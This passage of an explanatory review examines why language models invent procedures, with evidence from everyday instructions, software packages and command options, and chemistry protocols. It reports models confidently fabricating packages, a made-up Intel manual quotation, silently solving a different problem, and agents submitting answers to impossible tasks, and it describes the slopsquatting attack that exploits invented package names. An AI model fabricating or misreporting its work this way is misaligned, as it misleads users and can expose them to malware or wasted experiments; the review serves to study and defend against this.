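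Such grading certainly makes guessing the best strategy, but it is less certain that this is why models invent things. The paper reprints results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the later stage of training and matched it less well afterwards. That fits the paper's explanation, but the later stage changed many things at once. Isolating the effect of grading would require training the same model under two grading schemes and comparing how often it invents procedures.

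### Assembling instead of recalling

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that models can write solutions to math problems by drawing on many examples without copying any of them. The researchers asked two models 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple calculation. For each answer, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had made the model more or less likely to give it.

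For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For calculations, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. The influential documents instead tended to show how to do that kind of calculation. When the larger model worked out the slope of a line, pages giving the method in code or as a formula were among the top 100 documents for all 20 questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different.

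If models write everyday instructions in the same way, that could explain the dishwasher answer. Many pages describe resetting a machine by holding two buttons for a few seconds until the lights flash. A model can combine these elements into a reset procedure for a machine that has no reset. Although this method gives the right slope for new numbers, it gives the wrong buttons for a new dishwasher because they don't follow from a rule as the slope does.

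However, Ruis and colleagues studied only arithmetic, slopes and simple equations, and chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They therefore observed assembly only when it worked. They also examined only a sample of the training text, so they can't rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside it, though they consider this unlikely.

Two results from how-to instructions are consistent with this idea. Chang and colleagues gave a model extra training in which some web pages appeared up to ten times, then tested it on procedures from those pages. The model became far better at predicting the pages' text, but only slightly better at writing valid procedures. Its score rose from 14.0 to 16.5, with a peak of 17.3 for pages it had seen once.

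Rahmani and colleagues tested models on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, after nearly all the models had been released. After adjustment for topic and length, the models wrote procedures without a critical failure 16.2 percentage points less often, on average, than they did for older tasks. Their ability to spot a step that didn't belong fell by only 0.6 points. The models may be able to apply a general sense of how procedures go to new tasks without knowing the particular details. But the researchers also put the two sets of tasks together differently, which may account for some of the drop.

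### The pull of the typical process

A user could avoid some of these problems by giving the model the right procedure. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kourani, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stick to a process described to them when it differs from the usual one.

The researchers took four ordinary business processes, such as handling a complaint or a sales order, and made two altered versions of each. One ran backwards, so the sales order began with a confirmation and ended with the customer's first enquiry. The other kept the structure but shuffled the activities randomly within it. Ten language models read a description of each version and produced a formal model of the process, which was compared with all three versions on a scale from 0 to 1.

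When the models read the shuffled description of complaint handling, seven of the ten produced something closer to the standard process than to the one described. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 0.58 for similarity to the standard process and 0.12 for similarity to the description. The researchers then told the models to disregard background knowledge and rely entirely on the input. Only three models still produced something closer to the standard process, and o3's scores changed to 0.00 and 0.64.

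This is direct experimental evidence that what a model has learned about typical processes can override the text it is given. The effect varied a great deal, though. Without the added instruction, all ten models followed the backwards version of complaint handling closely, with similarities of 0.73 or more. When the instruction was added, seven still did, but the other three fell to 0.58 or less, and one of them, Kimi K2, dropped from 0.90 to 0.14. For the most complex process, an internal audit, many outputs resembled none of the three versions, which suggests that the task itself was hard for the models. The study is also small, and its models date from 2024 and 2025.

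The standard process in these experiments was a real one, so a model that drifted towards it was giving the wrong procedure for that company rather than making one up from nothing. The dishwasher answer may involve a similar drift towards what resets usually look like. If so, the drift is probably stronger when the user hasn't supplied a manual, because the model has no text describing the unusual case. Kourani and colleagues always supplied a description, so their results don't show whether this is true.

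### Familiar names

Another possible cause is that a model recognises the name of something without having learned the details needed to answer the question. Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Some patterns of activity inside the model lead it to decline a question, and these are active by default. When a question mentions a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other patterns suppress them and the model answers.

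When asked about a made-up person, Michael Batkin, the model kept to its default and declined to name a sport. When the researchers artificially switched on the patterns for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. Changing the model's internal activity and seeing the answer change gives stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would.

The same error can occur without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers attribute the error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model hadn't learned which papers were his.

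A question about resetting a dishwasher includes familiar names, such as the brand, the Start button and the Delay button. These may suppress the default in the same way, even if the model has learned nothing about how to reset that machine. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only people and papers. The wording of the request may also matter, and the evidence on that comes from software.

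## Software: commands, options and packages that do not exist

Invented procedures are easiest to catch in software. If a chatbot tells someone to run a program that doesn't exist, the computer usually returns an error within a second. Public catalogues also list many of the real names, so researchers can check thousands of answers without running any of them.

Both safeguards have gaps. Some wrong commands run without an error, and if chatbots keep recommending a package that isn't in a catalogue, someone may notice and publish one there under that name.

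### Installing a package by name

Programmers save time by installing packages of code that other people have shared. They install them by name from a public catalogue called a package registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a Python programmer types "pip install" followed by a name, the computer fetches whatever PyPI holds under exactly that name. Code in the package can start running during the installation.

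If a model made up the package name, the install command normally fails and the programmer loses a minute. But Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish a package, and that neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the names it makes up and publish harmful code under one of them. The next programmer who receives that name and runs the command will install the attacker's code.

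Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The word is a variation on "typosquatting", in which attackers register misspelled versions of popular names to catch people who mistype them.

Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed models repeatedly recommending the command "pip install huggingface-cli", although PyPI had no package of that name. As a test, Lanyado published a harmless package under the name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download new packages to copy or scan them, so the number of programmers who followed a model's advice was probably lower.

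### Requests that nobody can satisfy

To test whether models notice when a programming request has no valid answer, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 such requests in six programming languages. Some call for something mathematically impossible, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a stream of any length while using a fixed amount of memory. Others are planted-name tests, which check whether a model objects when told to use something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up package, compiler option or communication protocol.

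The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests as controls, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfect. Each control differs from an impossible request by a small edit, such as replacing the missing package with a real one that does the same job.

They gave all 361 requests to 17 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge model, sorted the 6,137 answers. On a sample of 138 answers, its labels matched human labels 94% of the time.

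The models wrote ungrounded code in response to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, such as one that corrects a misspelled package name and uses the real package. MiniMax-M3 wrote ungrounded code least often, on 23% of the impossible requests, and CodeLlama 7B most often, on 90%.

Only one of the 1,547 answers to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. The models that refused impossible requests were therefore distinguishing them from solvable ones, and showed little sign of being too cautious.

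One of the planted names was dotenv-vault-lite. In the request, a user on a deadline needs this npm package to load environment variables from a file. Environment variables are settings, often including passwords, that a program reads when it starts. The package does not exist, but DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, wrote what looks like a page of documentation for it.

The answer begins with the command that installs the package. It then gives the line of code that loads the package, a longer example and a version for TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript. The longer example has three options, which set the location of the settings file, its text encoding and whether to print debugging information. The answer ends with advice never to store the settings file in version control, where other people might see it.

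That last piece of advice is sound whichever package the user chooses. A real package, dotenv, has options with the same three names. The model may have carried them over to the longer name, which would fit the idea that models assemble procedures from familiar parts. A user who ran the install command would get an error unless someone had registered the name. Of the 17 models, 16 produced ungrounded code in response to the same request.

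MiniMax-M3 made a similar mistake with @secure-io/sanitize, a nonexistent package for removing dangerous code from content that users submit to a website. The model described it as a Microsoft library. A programmer who trusts Microsoft would have less reason to look the package up, and an attacker who registered the name would control part of the website's security.

### What larger models get right

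Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but their advantage was smaller when a plausible name referred to something that doesn't exist. The table shows how often models in each size group wrote ungrounded code. The last column covers only missing packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

| Model size | Impossible tasks | Plausible missing names | Missing JavaScript and Rust packages |
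|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that the impossible tasks break rules that textbooks explain and many web pages repeat. Package names are arbitrary, so no rule determines whether somebody has published one called dotenv-vault-lite.

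The table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, while the five largest date from 2025 and 2026, so some of the improvement may come from newer training methods. The models with up to 32 billion parameters also ran in a compressed form, unlike the larger ones.

Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, allow a closer comparison because they belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. Both wrote ungrounded code on 46% of all the impossible requests. The larger model did so slightly less often on impossible tasks (26% against 30%), but the two were almost level on missing names (80% and 79%).

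MiniMax-M3 is the exception among the large models. It wrote ungrounded code for only 31% of the plausible missing names, but on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it reasoned for so long that it reached its output limit without giving an answer. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit eightfold, it finished 23 of the 28 answers.

All 17 models had downloadable weights, so these rates may not hold for closed models such as Claude and GPT. The researchers expect larger models alone won't solve the problem, and they recommend checking package names against registries. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies a related idea while the model is still writing.

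### Errors with no warning

Of the ungrounded answers, 66% were confident fabrications, which are invented content with no warning that it might be wrong. Another 19% began with a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still included the code. Most of the rest solved a different problem without telling the user. These percentages are less reliable than the overall rates, because the judge model's labels for the type of behaviour matched the human labels only 67% of the time.

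The three models with the lowest rates of ungrounded code included a warning in 29% of their ungrounded answers, compared with 4% for CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B. This suggests that a model may learn to detect a problem before it learns to stop in response.

About 47% of the ungrounded answers would fail when the programmer tried to install, load or compile something that doesn't exist. Another 43% would run normally without exposing the mistake, because the code uses only real parts and the false claim is in a comment, a name or the explanation.

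One request in this second group is for code that relies on certain processors writing 64 bytes to memory in a single indivisible step, which the processors don't guarantee. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B supported this assumption with a made-up quotation from Intel's manual and wrote a program that relied on the assumption. Such a program could pass its tests and corrupt data months later.

In 18% of the ungrounded answers about planted names that sounded plausible but didn't exist, the code would still run, because the model had written ordinary working code and attached the made-up name to it. Checking package names against a registry would not catch these answers.

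### How wording changes the answer

Dasu and colleagues phrased their requests in ten ways, and requests that sounded like routine work led to the most invention. Answers were ungrounded 64% of the time when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and 63% when the user was modernising a service. The rate was 44% for a "quick question" and 43% for someone learning the language. The documentation wording produced a rate 21 percentage points higher than the quick-question and learner wordings (95% confidence interval 8 to 34).

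Pressure doesn't seem to explain the difference, because requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a technical lead fell in the middle, at 52% and 56%. The highest-scoring wordings all treat the use of the package as settled, whereas a question allows the answer that the package doesn't exist.

This evidence is weaker than it would be if every request had been tested in every wording. Each request appeared in only one wording, so the documentation group might have contained harder requests. The wordings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but differences between requests of the same type could still have affected the results.

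The details of a request mattered more than which model answered it. Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in results, and differences between models accounted for 15%. For 33 of the 270 requests, at least 16 models produced ungrounded code, while for ten requests no model did.

Models treated misspelled names of real packages as correct only 14% of the time, but they accepted made-up npm packages with correctly spelled names 94% of the time. The made-up names often contain a familiar one, as express-fastrouter contains the name of the popular package Express. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that familiar names can suppress a model's tendency to decline, although nobody examined these models' internal activity.

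The rate also depended on the programming language. It was 87% for Rust packages, 63% for both Python and Go, and 33% for Java.

### Names that models supply themselves

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names in response to ordinary requests. This differs from a planted-name test, in which the user supplies the false name. The researchers took questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and had a model write others from descriptions of real packages. Sixteen models then produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

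The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages would help with the original question. They then compared each name with a list from the registry. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

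Few of the made-up names were misspellings of popular packages or names of packages that had been removed. Only 13.4% of the made-up Python names were within two characters of one of the 20,000 most popular packages, and nearly half differed by six characters or more. Packages that had existed before 2023 but had since disappeared from PyPI made up 0.17% of the names. A larger share, 8.7%, were real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python.

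An attacker needs a made-up package name that the model will produce again. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 requests that had produced a made-up name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur by asking the same question a few times.

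In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov first published the results in May. In a revised analysis from November, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages in the models' answers didn't exist.

These figures are about a fifth lower than the ones from May. The earlier version had counted some correct code as invented, because a package can have one name for installing it and another for loading it in a program. For example, programmers install "opencv-python" but load it as "cv2". The old registry lists were also out of date, so the revised analysis checked every name against the live registries using two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

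The large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group, since DeepSeek's rate of 4.8% was close to those of Gemini and GPT. But the best model of 2026 did no better than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. The comparison across years isn't exact, because Spracklen's team asked models to list packages, while Churilov read the names from install commands and code. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look lower.

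*WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used requests from real conversations with chatbots, also found fewer made-up names in newer models, and reported that these were mostly one-off mistakes. But in Churilov's results, all five models made up the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the revised data, but about 42% of all mentions of packages that didn't exist. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models.

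Small models that people can run on their own computers are often much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, invented packages at an average rate of 24.7% for Python. Counting modules that come with Python as made-up packages would have raised the average to 32.3%.

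People often compress a model so that it fits on their own machine. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects the rate of made-up packages in install commands for the Go language. On one set of requests, strong compression raised the rate from 54% to 99% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. But on another set, compression lowered the rate from 34% to 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The test counted any package address that didn't respond as made up, so it would include a real package with a mistyped address.

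In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) show how much the results depend on the choice of requests. They gave 300 requests for Python code to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A program checked the package names in each answer and gave the model a second attempt if any looked suspicious. The model failed both attempts on 0 to 10% of requests for routine tasks, depending on the topic, but on 40 to 73% of those designed to draw out invented names.

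However, these rates include more than invented names. The program raised 179 flags, often repeating a name, and half were for names already on PyPI. The researchers regard these packages as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Some flags may also have been wrong, because the program took names from the lines of code that load packages. Programmers correctly write "skimage" to load the real package scikit-image, for instance, so the program could mark a correct answer as suspicious, much as Churilov's first analysis did.

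### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Both main studies tested DeepSeek V3.2. In Churilov's test, 0.8% of its answers to JavaScript questions contained a made-up package. In the test by Dasu and colleagues, it accepted every made-up npm package. Both results can be correct, because the first test measured how often the model made up packages itself and the second measured how often it accepted made-up ones.

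The rate for ordinary requests measures how often a model introduces a false package name, and the rate for planted names measures how often it accepts one from the user. In an ordinary request, the model can usually choose a famous package that appears in thousands of tutorials, which lowers the first rate. When the user supplies a false name, the only good response is to object.

To estimate the risk to users from planted names, we would also need to know how often people ask for packages that don't exist. Suppose one request in 200 contains such a name, perhaps because a colleague misremembered it, and the model treats the package as real in 90% of those cases. Only 0.45% of all answers would then be wrong for this reason. A model could therefore do very badly on a planted-name test and still make few such errors in everyday use.

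Rates for ordinary requests also depend on what researchers count. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of made-up packages as a share of packages mentioned, at 5.0%, but the lowest as a share of answers, at 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer with no code can't contain a made-up package.

### Whether anyone registers the names

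In April 2025, Spracklen told a reporter that there had been no confirmed attacks of this kind (IT Brew, *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations*, 2025). Churilov has since measured how often people register the names that models make up. Within about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names in the revised data. At least one of the resulting packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Nobody knows whether its creator got the name from a model.

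Churilov had accidentally made the list of 104 shared names public in April 2026, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Only one of them was among the 25, about the same rate as for the other names. But the groups were small, so a rise to anything below about 10% could have gone undetected.

Models also recommended at least 23 package names that had belonged to malware the registries later took down. These packages once existed, so the models may have learned their names from real pages.

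A model can also recommend a real package that has nothing to do with the user's problem. Dasu and colleagues describe an answer in which a model recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package called pywfm, but it is a tool for a type of statistical model. The install command would succeed, and checking that the name exists would not reveal that the model had invented what the package does.

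### Command options, buttons and menus

Many commands take options, which are short codes that change what a program does. Published figures on how often models invent options are hard to find. Dasu's planted names include some made-up options, and one request is to compile a Rust program with "-Zsecure-runtime". gpt-oss 120B explained that the option was experimental and required a special version of the compiler, then gave commands for installing that version and a table of problems and solutions. Real Rust options that start with -Z do require that version, so the model applied a true rule to an option that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models went along with this request, but this shows only how they respond when a user supplies the option.

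Command options have no public registry like those for packages, so checking that one exists usually means consulting the program's manual and help text, which may be incomplete. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. It caught about 92% of the options that didn't exist, but also flagged 10% of the valid commands because it had missed some real options in the help text. Althoubi made the faulty commands by altering correct ones, so the study doesn't measure how often models produce them.

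A made-up option usually causes an error. It is more dangerous when a model names a real option but describes its effect wrongly. In rsync, a program for copying files, the option "-n" shows what would happen without copying anything. In the common command cp, "-n" prevents existing files from being overwritten. If a model recommends "cp -n" to preview a copy and the user runs it, the computer will copy the files and report no error.

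*KaliBench* (2026), a test of commands for security tools, has a model check the reference commands for both mistakes. The model must reject a command if it uses an option that the tool's documentation doesn't list, or if the documented features can't do what the user asked.

The nearest evidence about on-screen buttons comes from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate software. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saved the state of an agent's task just before a likely mistake and asked different models for the next action. In some tests the goal was impossible, for example because the user wanted to fill in a field that the page didn't have, and the right response was to report the problem.

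On these impossible tasks, models from 2024 and 2025 took an ungrounded action between 35% and 65% of the time. In some cases a model assumed that a missing button was there and tried to click it. The figures also include other kinds of ungrounded action, so they don't measure how often models invented buttons. The judge model agreed with human labels on only about 76% of a sample of answers from the whole test.

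These agents also had a description of the screen. A person who asks a chatbot where a phone setting is often doesn't provide one, so the model has to rely on what it learned about a menu that may have changed since. How2Bench doesn't cover such questions. The user will notice if the menu is missing, but won't know whether the setting has moved or never existed.

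## Chemistry: procedures that only an experiment can settle

A made-up package name usually causes an error within a second, but a chemist who follows a made-up laboratory procedure may work for a day before finding that the flask contains no product. Even then the cause may be unclear, because good procedures also fail when someone uses a damp solvent or misreads a thermometer. Databases of published reactions help, but they can't confirm a procedure for a reaction that nobody has tried, and chemists often want instructions for such reactions.

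### What a laboratory procedure contains

A chemical equation gives the starting materials and the product. As *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions* explains, a chemist also needs the exact sequence of operations and the best conditions to carry out the reaction, such as the temperature and the solvent (the liquid in which the reaction takes place). Chemists usually start from a published procedure for a similar reaction and adjust it by trial and error.

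In a common teaching experiment, students make isopentyl acetate, a liquid that smells of bananas. They mix acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, with isopentyl alcohol and add a little strong acid to speed up the reaction. They heat the mixture for about an hour, let it cool, and separate the product by washing the mixture with water and with baking soda solution, which removes leftover acid. Finally, they dry the liquid and distill it, keeping the part that boils near 142 °C.

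A procedure can fail even if it contains only real chemicals and ordinary operations. If the students add the baking soda before heating, it neutralises both acids and almost no product forms. The reaction also runs backwards when there is a lot of water, so too much water at the start can leave them with very little product. Ethanol is a common solvent, but here it would react with the acetic acid and form a different product, ethyl acetate. If the instructions give 131 °C for the distillation, the students will collect unreacted isopentyl alcohol and throw the product away.

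Someone with the published procedure could correct each of these mistakes, so they are errors in a grounded procedure. A model would be inventing a procedure if it presented this shortcut as established: stir the two liquids with baking soda for ten minutes at room temperature. No source supports this, and it can't work, because baking soda turns acetic acid into a salt that doesn't react with the alcohol.

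The students would soon notice that nothing smelled of bananas. But a research chemist often ends up with a white powder that looks just like the starting material, and must use an instrument to identify it.

### Grading procedures on paper

Researchers usually test a model's laboratory procedures by comparing them with published ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* for QFANG, a model that writes procedures for making carbon-based compounds. QFANG is given the equation for a reaction and writes a procedure using 24 standard operations, such as adding, filtering and changing the temperature. The researchers collected 905,990 reactions and their procedures from patents, trained QFANG on the older ones, and tested it on those from July 2023 to June 2024.

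The researchers compared QFANG with general models, including GPT-5. To help GPT-5, but not QFANG, they added procedures for the most similar reactions in the training data to the prompt.

The first set of measures compared the wording of the generated procedures with that of the patent. One, BLEU, counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share. QFANG scored 61.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 56.4 with one example in its prompt and 54.4 with three. Another measure compared the sequence of operations. Copying the procedure for the most similar known reaction scored 65.1 on this measure, higher than GPT-5's 61.1 with three examples. A procedure for a different reaction can therefore look much like the right one.

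Liu's team regarded such measures as inadequate and used GPT-5 as a judge model. The judge received the patent's procedure, the model's procedure and a rubric worth 100 points:

- 40 points for the main reaction, including the proportions of the ingredients
- 30 for separating and purifying the product
- 20 for conditions, such as solvents and reagents (the substances that bring about the reaction)
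- 10 for safety and modern practice, with penalties for outdated or toxic ingredients

The researchers tested the judge by corrupting some of the patents' procedures. In one version they replaced an important reagent with one that made no chemical sense. In another they swapped two critical steps, and in a third they did both. They also made harmless edits, such as writing "MeOH" for methanol, to see whether the judge would penalise those too.

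| Procedure | Judge's average score |
|---|---|
| Patent procedure with harmless edits | 90.5 |
| Written by QFANG | 78.2 |
| Written by GPT-5 with three examples | 67.8 |
| Patent procedure with two steps swapped | 39.7 |
| Patent procedure with one reagent replaced | 39.1 |
| Patent procedure with both errors | 26.8 |

Each type of error lowered the judge's scores by about 50 points on average compared with the harmless edits. The averages don't show how many individual corrupted procedures still scored well.

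Liu's team didn't publish word-overlap scores for the corrupted versions, but by a rough calculation the corruptions would barely lower them. Replacing the name of one reagent in the middle of a 100-word procedure would leave 93 of its 97 runs of four words intact and give a BLEU score of about 97. Swapping two neighbouring steps would give a score of about 95. Both ruined procedures would score far higher than the ones QFANG writes.

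Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of word overlap in biology, where it can reward a procedure whose steps are out of order. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, they replace it with a score that compares the actions, objects and settings step by step.

The test of QFANG's judge was easier than checking an answer in a real laboratory, because the judge was given the correct procedure and could find a strange reagent by comparing the two texts. A chemist who asks a model for a procedure usually has no correct version to compare it with, and the results don't show how well the judge would do without one. The harmless edits were also very mild. A different method that works just as well might lose many points, and the researchers didn't test that.

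The patents aren't always reliable. Liu's team found that many had wrong proportions or incomplete instructions, and that their writers sometimes cared more about protecting an invention than about helping others repeat it. In one patent, the chemists used about five times as much of one ingredient as of the other and obtained only 4% of the possible product. QFANG's written reasoning specified 1.2 times as much, but its procedure used 1.1 times. The researchers present the lower proportion as a correction of the patent, and it may well be an improvement, but they report no experiment that compares the two.

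Format may also explain part of QFANG's lead over GPT-5. The judge took off points when an answer departed from a machine-readable layout, which QFANG had learned in training and GPT-5 had to pick up from examples. But the researchers also describe differences in chemistry. For one step in a well-known synthesis from the 1950s, GPT-5 proposed a standard method that works on simpler molecules but would probably have broken this one apart. QFANG proposed the gentler reagent that the original chemists had used.

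Another model, Phi-4-reasoning, misread a reaction that removes hydrogen from an alcohol as one that attaches a new group of atoms, and proposed reagents for attaching that group. A chemist who followed this procedure might have run a reaction that worked but made the wrong compound.

### Plausible, workable and already done

A single score can hide the difference between a step that makes chemical sense and one that works. Hassen, Bernatavicius and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry*, asked chemists separately whether a step made chemical sense and whether it would work. They studied retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ones that a chemist could use to make it.

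The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest reactions that could form particular bonds in five drug-like molecules that chemists had already made. The model made 63 suggestions. For each molecule, a chemist who had worked on it in the laboratory answered the same set of questions about every suggestion. The table shows how many suggestions received a yes.

| Molecule | Suggestions | Chemically plausible | Reasoning sound | Could work in a laboratory | Already done for this molecule |
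|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DH376 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| LEI-102 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| LEI-105 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| LEI-401 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| LEI-515 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| All | 63 | 57 (90.5%) | 46 (73.0%) | 49 (77.8%) | 16 (25.4%) |

The gap between "plausible" and "could work" is 12.7 percentage points, or eight suggestions. LEI-105 and LEI-515 account for seven of the eight, while LEI-102 and LEI-401 show no gap. Plausibility therefore seems to predict whether a reaction will work much better for some molecules than for others, although five molecules are too few to explain why.

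The gap between "could work" and "already done" is much larger, at 52.4 points. The model often suggested several reactions for the same bond, and a chemist making the molecule needs only one, so the gap isn't a failure rate. Most of the other 33 suggestions may be good alternatives, but nobody has run them, so the 77.8% figure is expert opinion about mostly untested reactions.

A suggested reaction may be grounded even if nobody has tried it on a particular molecule, provided that it works on many similar molecules and nothing in this one would interfere. The soundness of the model's reasoning therefore matters. For LEI-401, the chemist thought all 11 suggestions could work but accepted the model's reasoning for only seven.

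Hassen and colleagues traced many of the errors to the model misreading the molecule, such as by putting a chlorine atom in the wrong place, and then reasoning about a molecule that the chemist didn't have. In a second stage, the model proposed starting molecules for 19 of the suggestions, and the chemists judged 73 of its 98 proposals correct. The researchers didn't ask for a full procedure in either stage. That would also have needed amounts, temperatures and a way to purify the product, giving the model more chances to make mistakes.

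### Recognising hazards

The questionnaire didn't cover safety, and a procedure with a high yield can still injure the person who follows it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduced LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of a mistake. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios with a total of 3,128 open-ended tasks.

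None of the 19 models tested got more than 70% on identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on structured questions but had no clear advantage on open-ended ones, which are closer to what a chemist would ask. The newest models may do better. The test measures whether a model recognises a danger that someone else has described, so it doesn't show how often models write dangerous procedures.

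Safety has little weight in some other evaluations. Under the rubric for QFANG, a procedure that got no marks for safety and full marks for everything else would score 90, almost the same as a patent procedure with harmless edits.

### Calculations that finish with the wrong answer

Models can answer chemistry questions well and still be poor at chemistry research. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which scores on questions about a field didn't reliably predict competence in the laboratory.

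*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,078 research tasks and 75 chemistry tools. The tasks include planning a synthesis, calculating energies and identifying a compound from measurements. Programs checked the results against published answers or the task's requirements. For laboratory work, the agents used robot simulators and previously published measurements.

GLM-5.3 scored highest of the 14 models, at 0.545 out of 1, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 0.540. The lowest score was 0.302. Without the tools, GLM-5.3 scored 0.239. The 14 models included no Claude or Gemini models, and the only OpenAI models were gpt-oss 20B and 120B, so the strongest current models might score considerably higher.

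Agents did best at turning a written procedure into a structured list of ingredients, amounts and conditions, where the top score was 0.715. The top score fell to 0.453 when they had to choose the reagents, solvents and temperature themselves, and to 0.310 when they had to plan a whole route to a molecule. This resembles the earlier finding that models learn the form of a procedure before they learn to write valid ones. But the scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first task gave partial credit, while a route earned nothing unless it matched the one in the patent. The two DeepSeek models lost more points for usable routes that differed from the patent than for unusable ones.

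Many wrong answers came from software that had run normally. In one case, an agent based on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had to calculate the energy needed to start a reaction, but it chose settings that couldn't properly describe a negatively charged particle in the reaction. All six calculations finished, and the agent reported the incorrect result. All 14 models made errors in energy calculations even when each run finished and there was computing time to spare.

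The agents were also bad at predicting that a reaction would fail. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the most that could form. It considered whether an additive might disable the catalyst, dismissed the idea as "speculative" and predicted 80%, but chemists had measured 0.5%. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of the models' 140 predictions was within 10 percentage points of the measurement. Every model's average prediction was too high.

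If a model predicts that nearly every reaction will work, a likely reason is that chemists publish far more reactions that worked than reactions that didn't, so its training data includes few descriptions of failure. Asking such a model whether its own procedure will work is unlikely to help much.

No molecule could meet the requirements of seven of the design tasks, so the correct response was to submit nothing. The agents still submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a requirement "cannot be satisfied". Coding models behaved similarly when Dasu and colleagues asked them for impossible programs.

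### Procedures that chemists carried out

MOSAIC, a system developed at Yale University, writes complete procedures that chemists have tested in the laboratory. According to Lab Manager's *Yale Launches AI Platform That Generates Experimental Chemistry Protocols*, it combines 2,498 specialised models, each covering a different area of chemistry, and draws on millions of documented procedures. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review article, gives its success rate as 71%. Digital Watch's *Yale researchers unveil AI platform for faster chemistry discovery* reports that chemists have used it to make dozens of previously unreported compounds.

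These experiments are stronger evidence than a judge model's score because the procedures had to work in the lab. Some of the compounds were new, so no published procedure for making them could have existed. MOSAIC adapted procedures for related reactions, much as a chemist would, and the experiments showed which adaptations worked.

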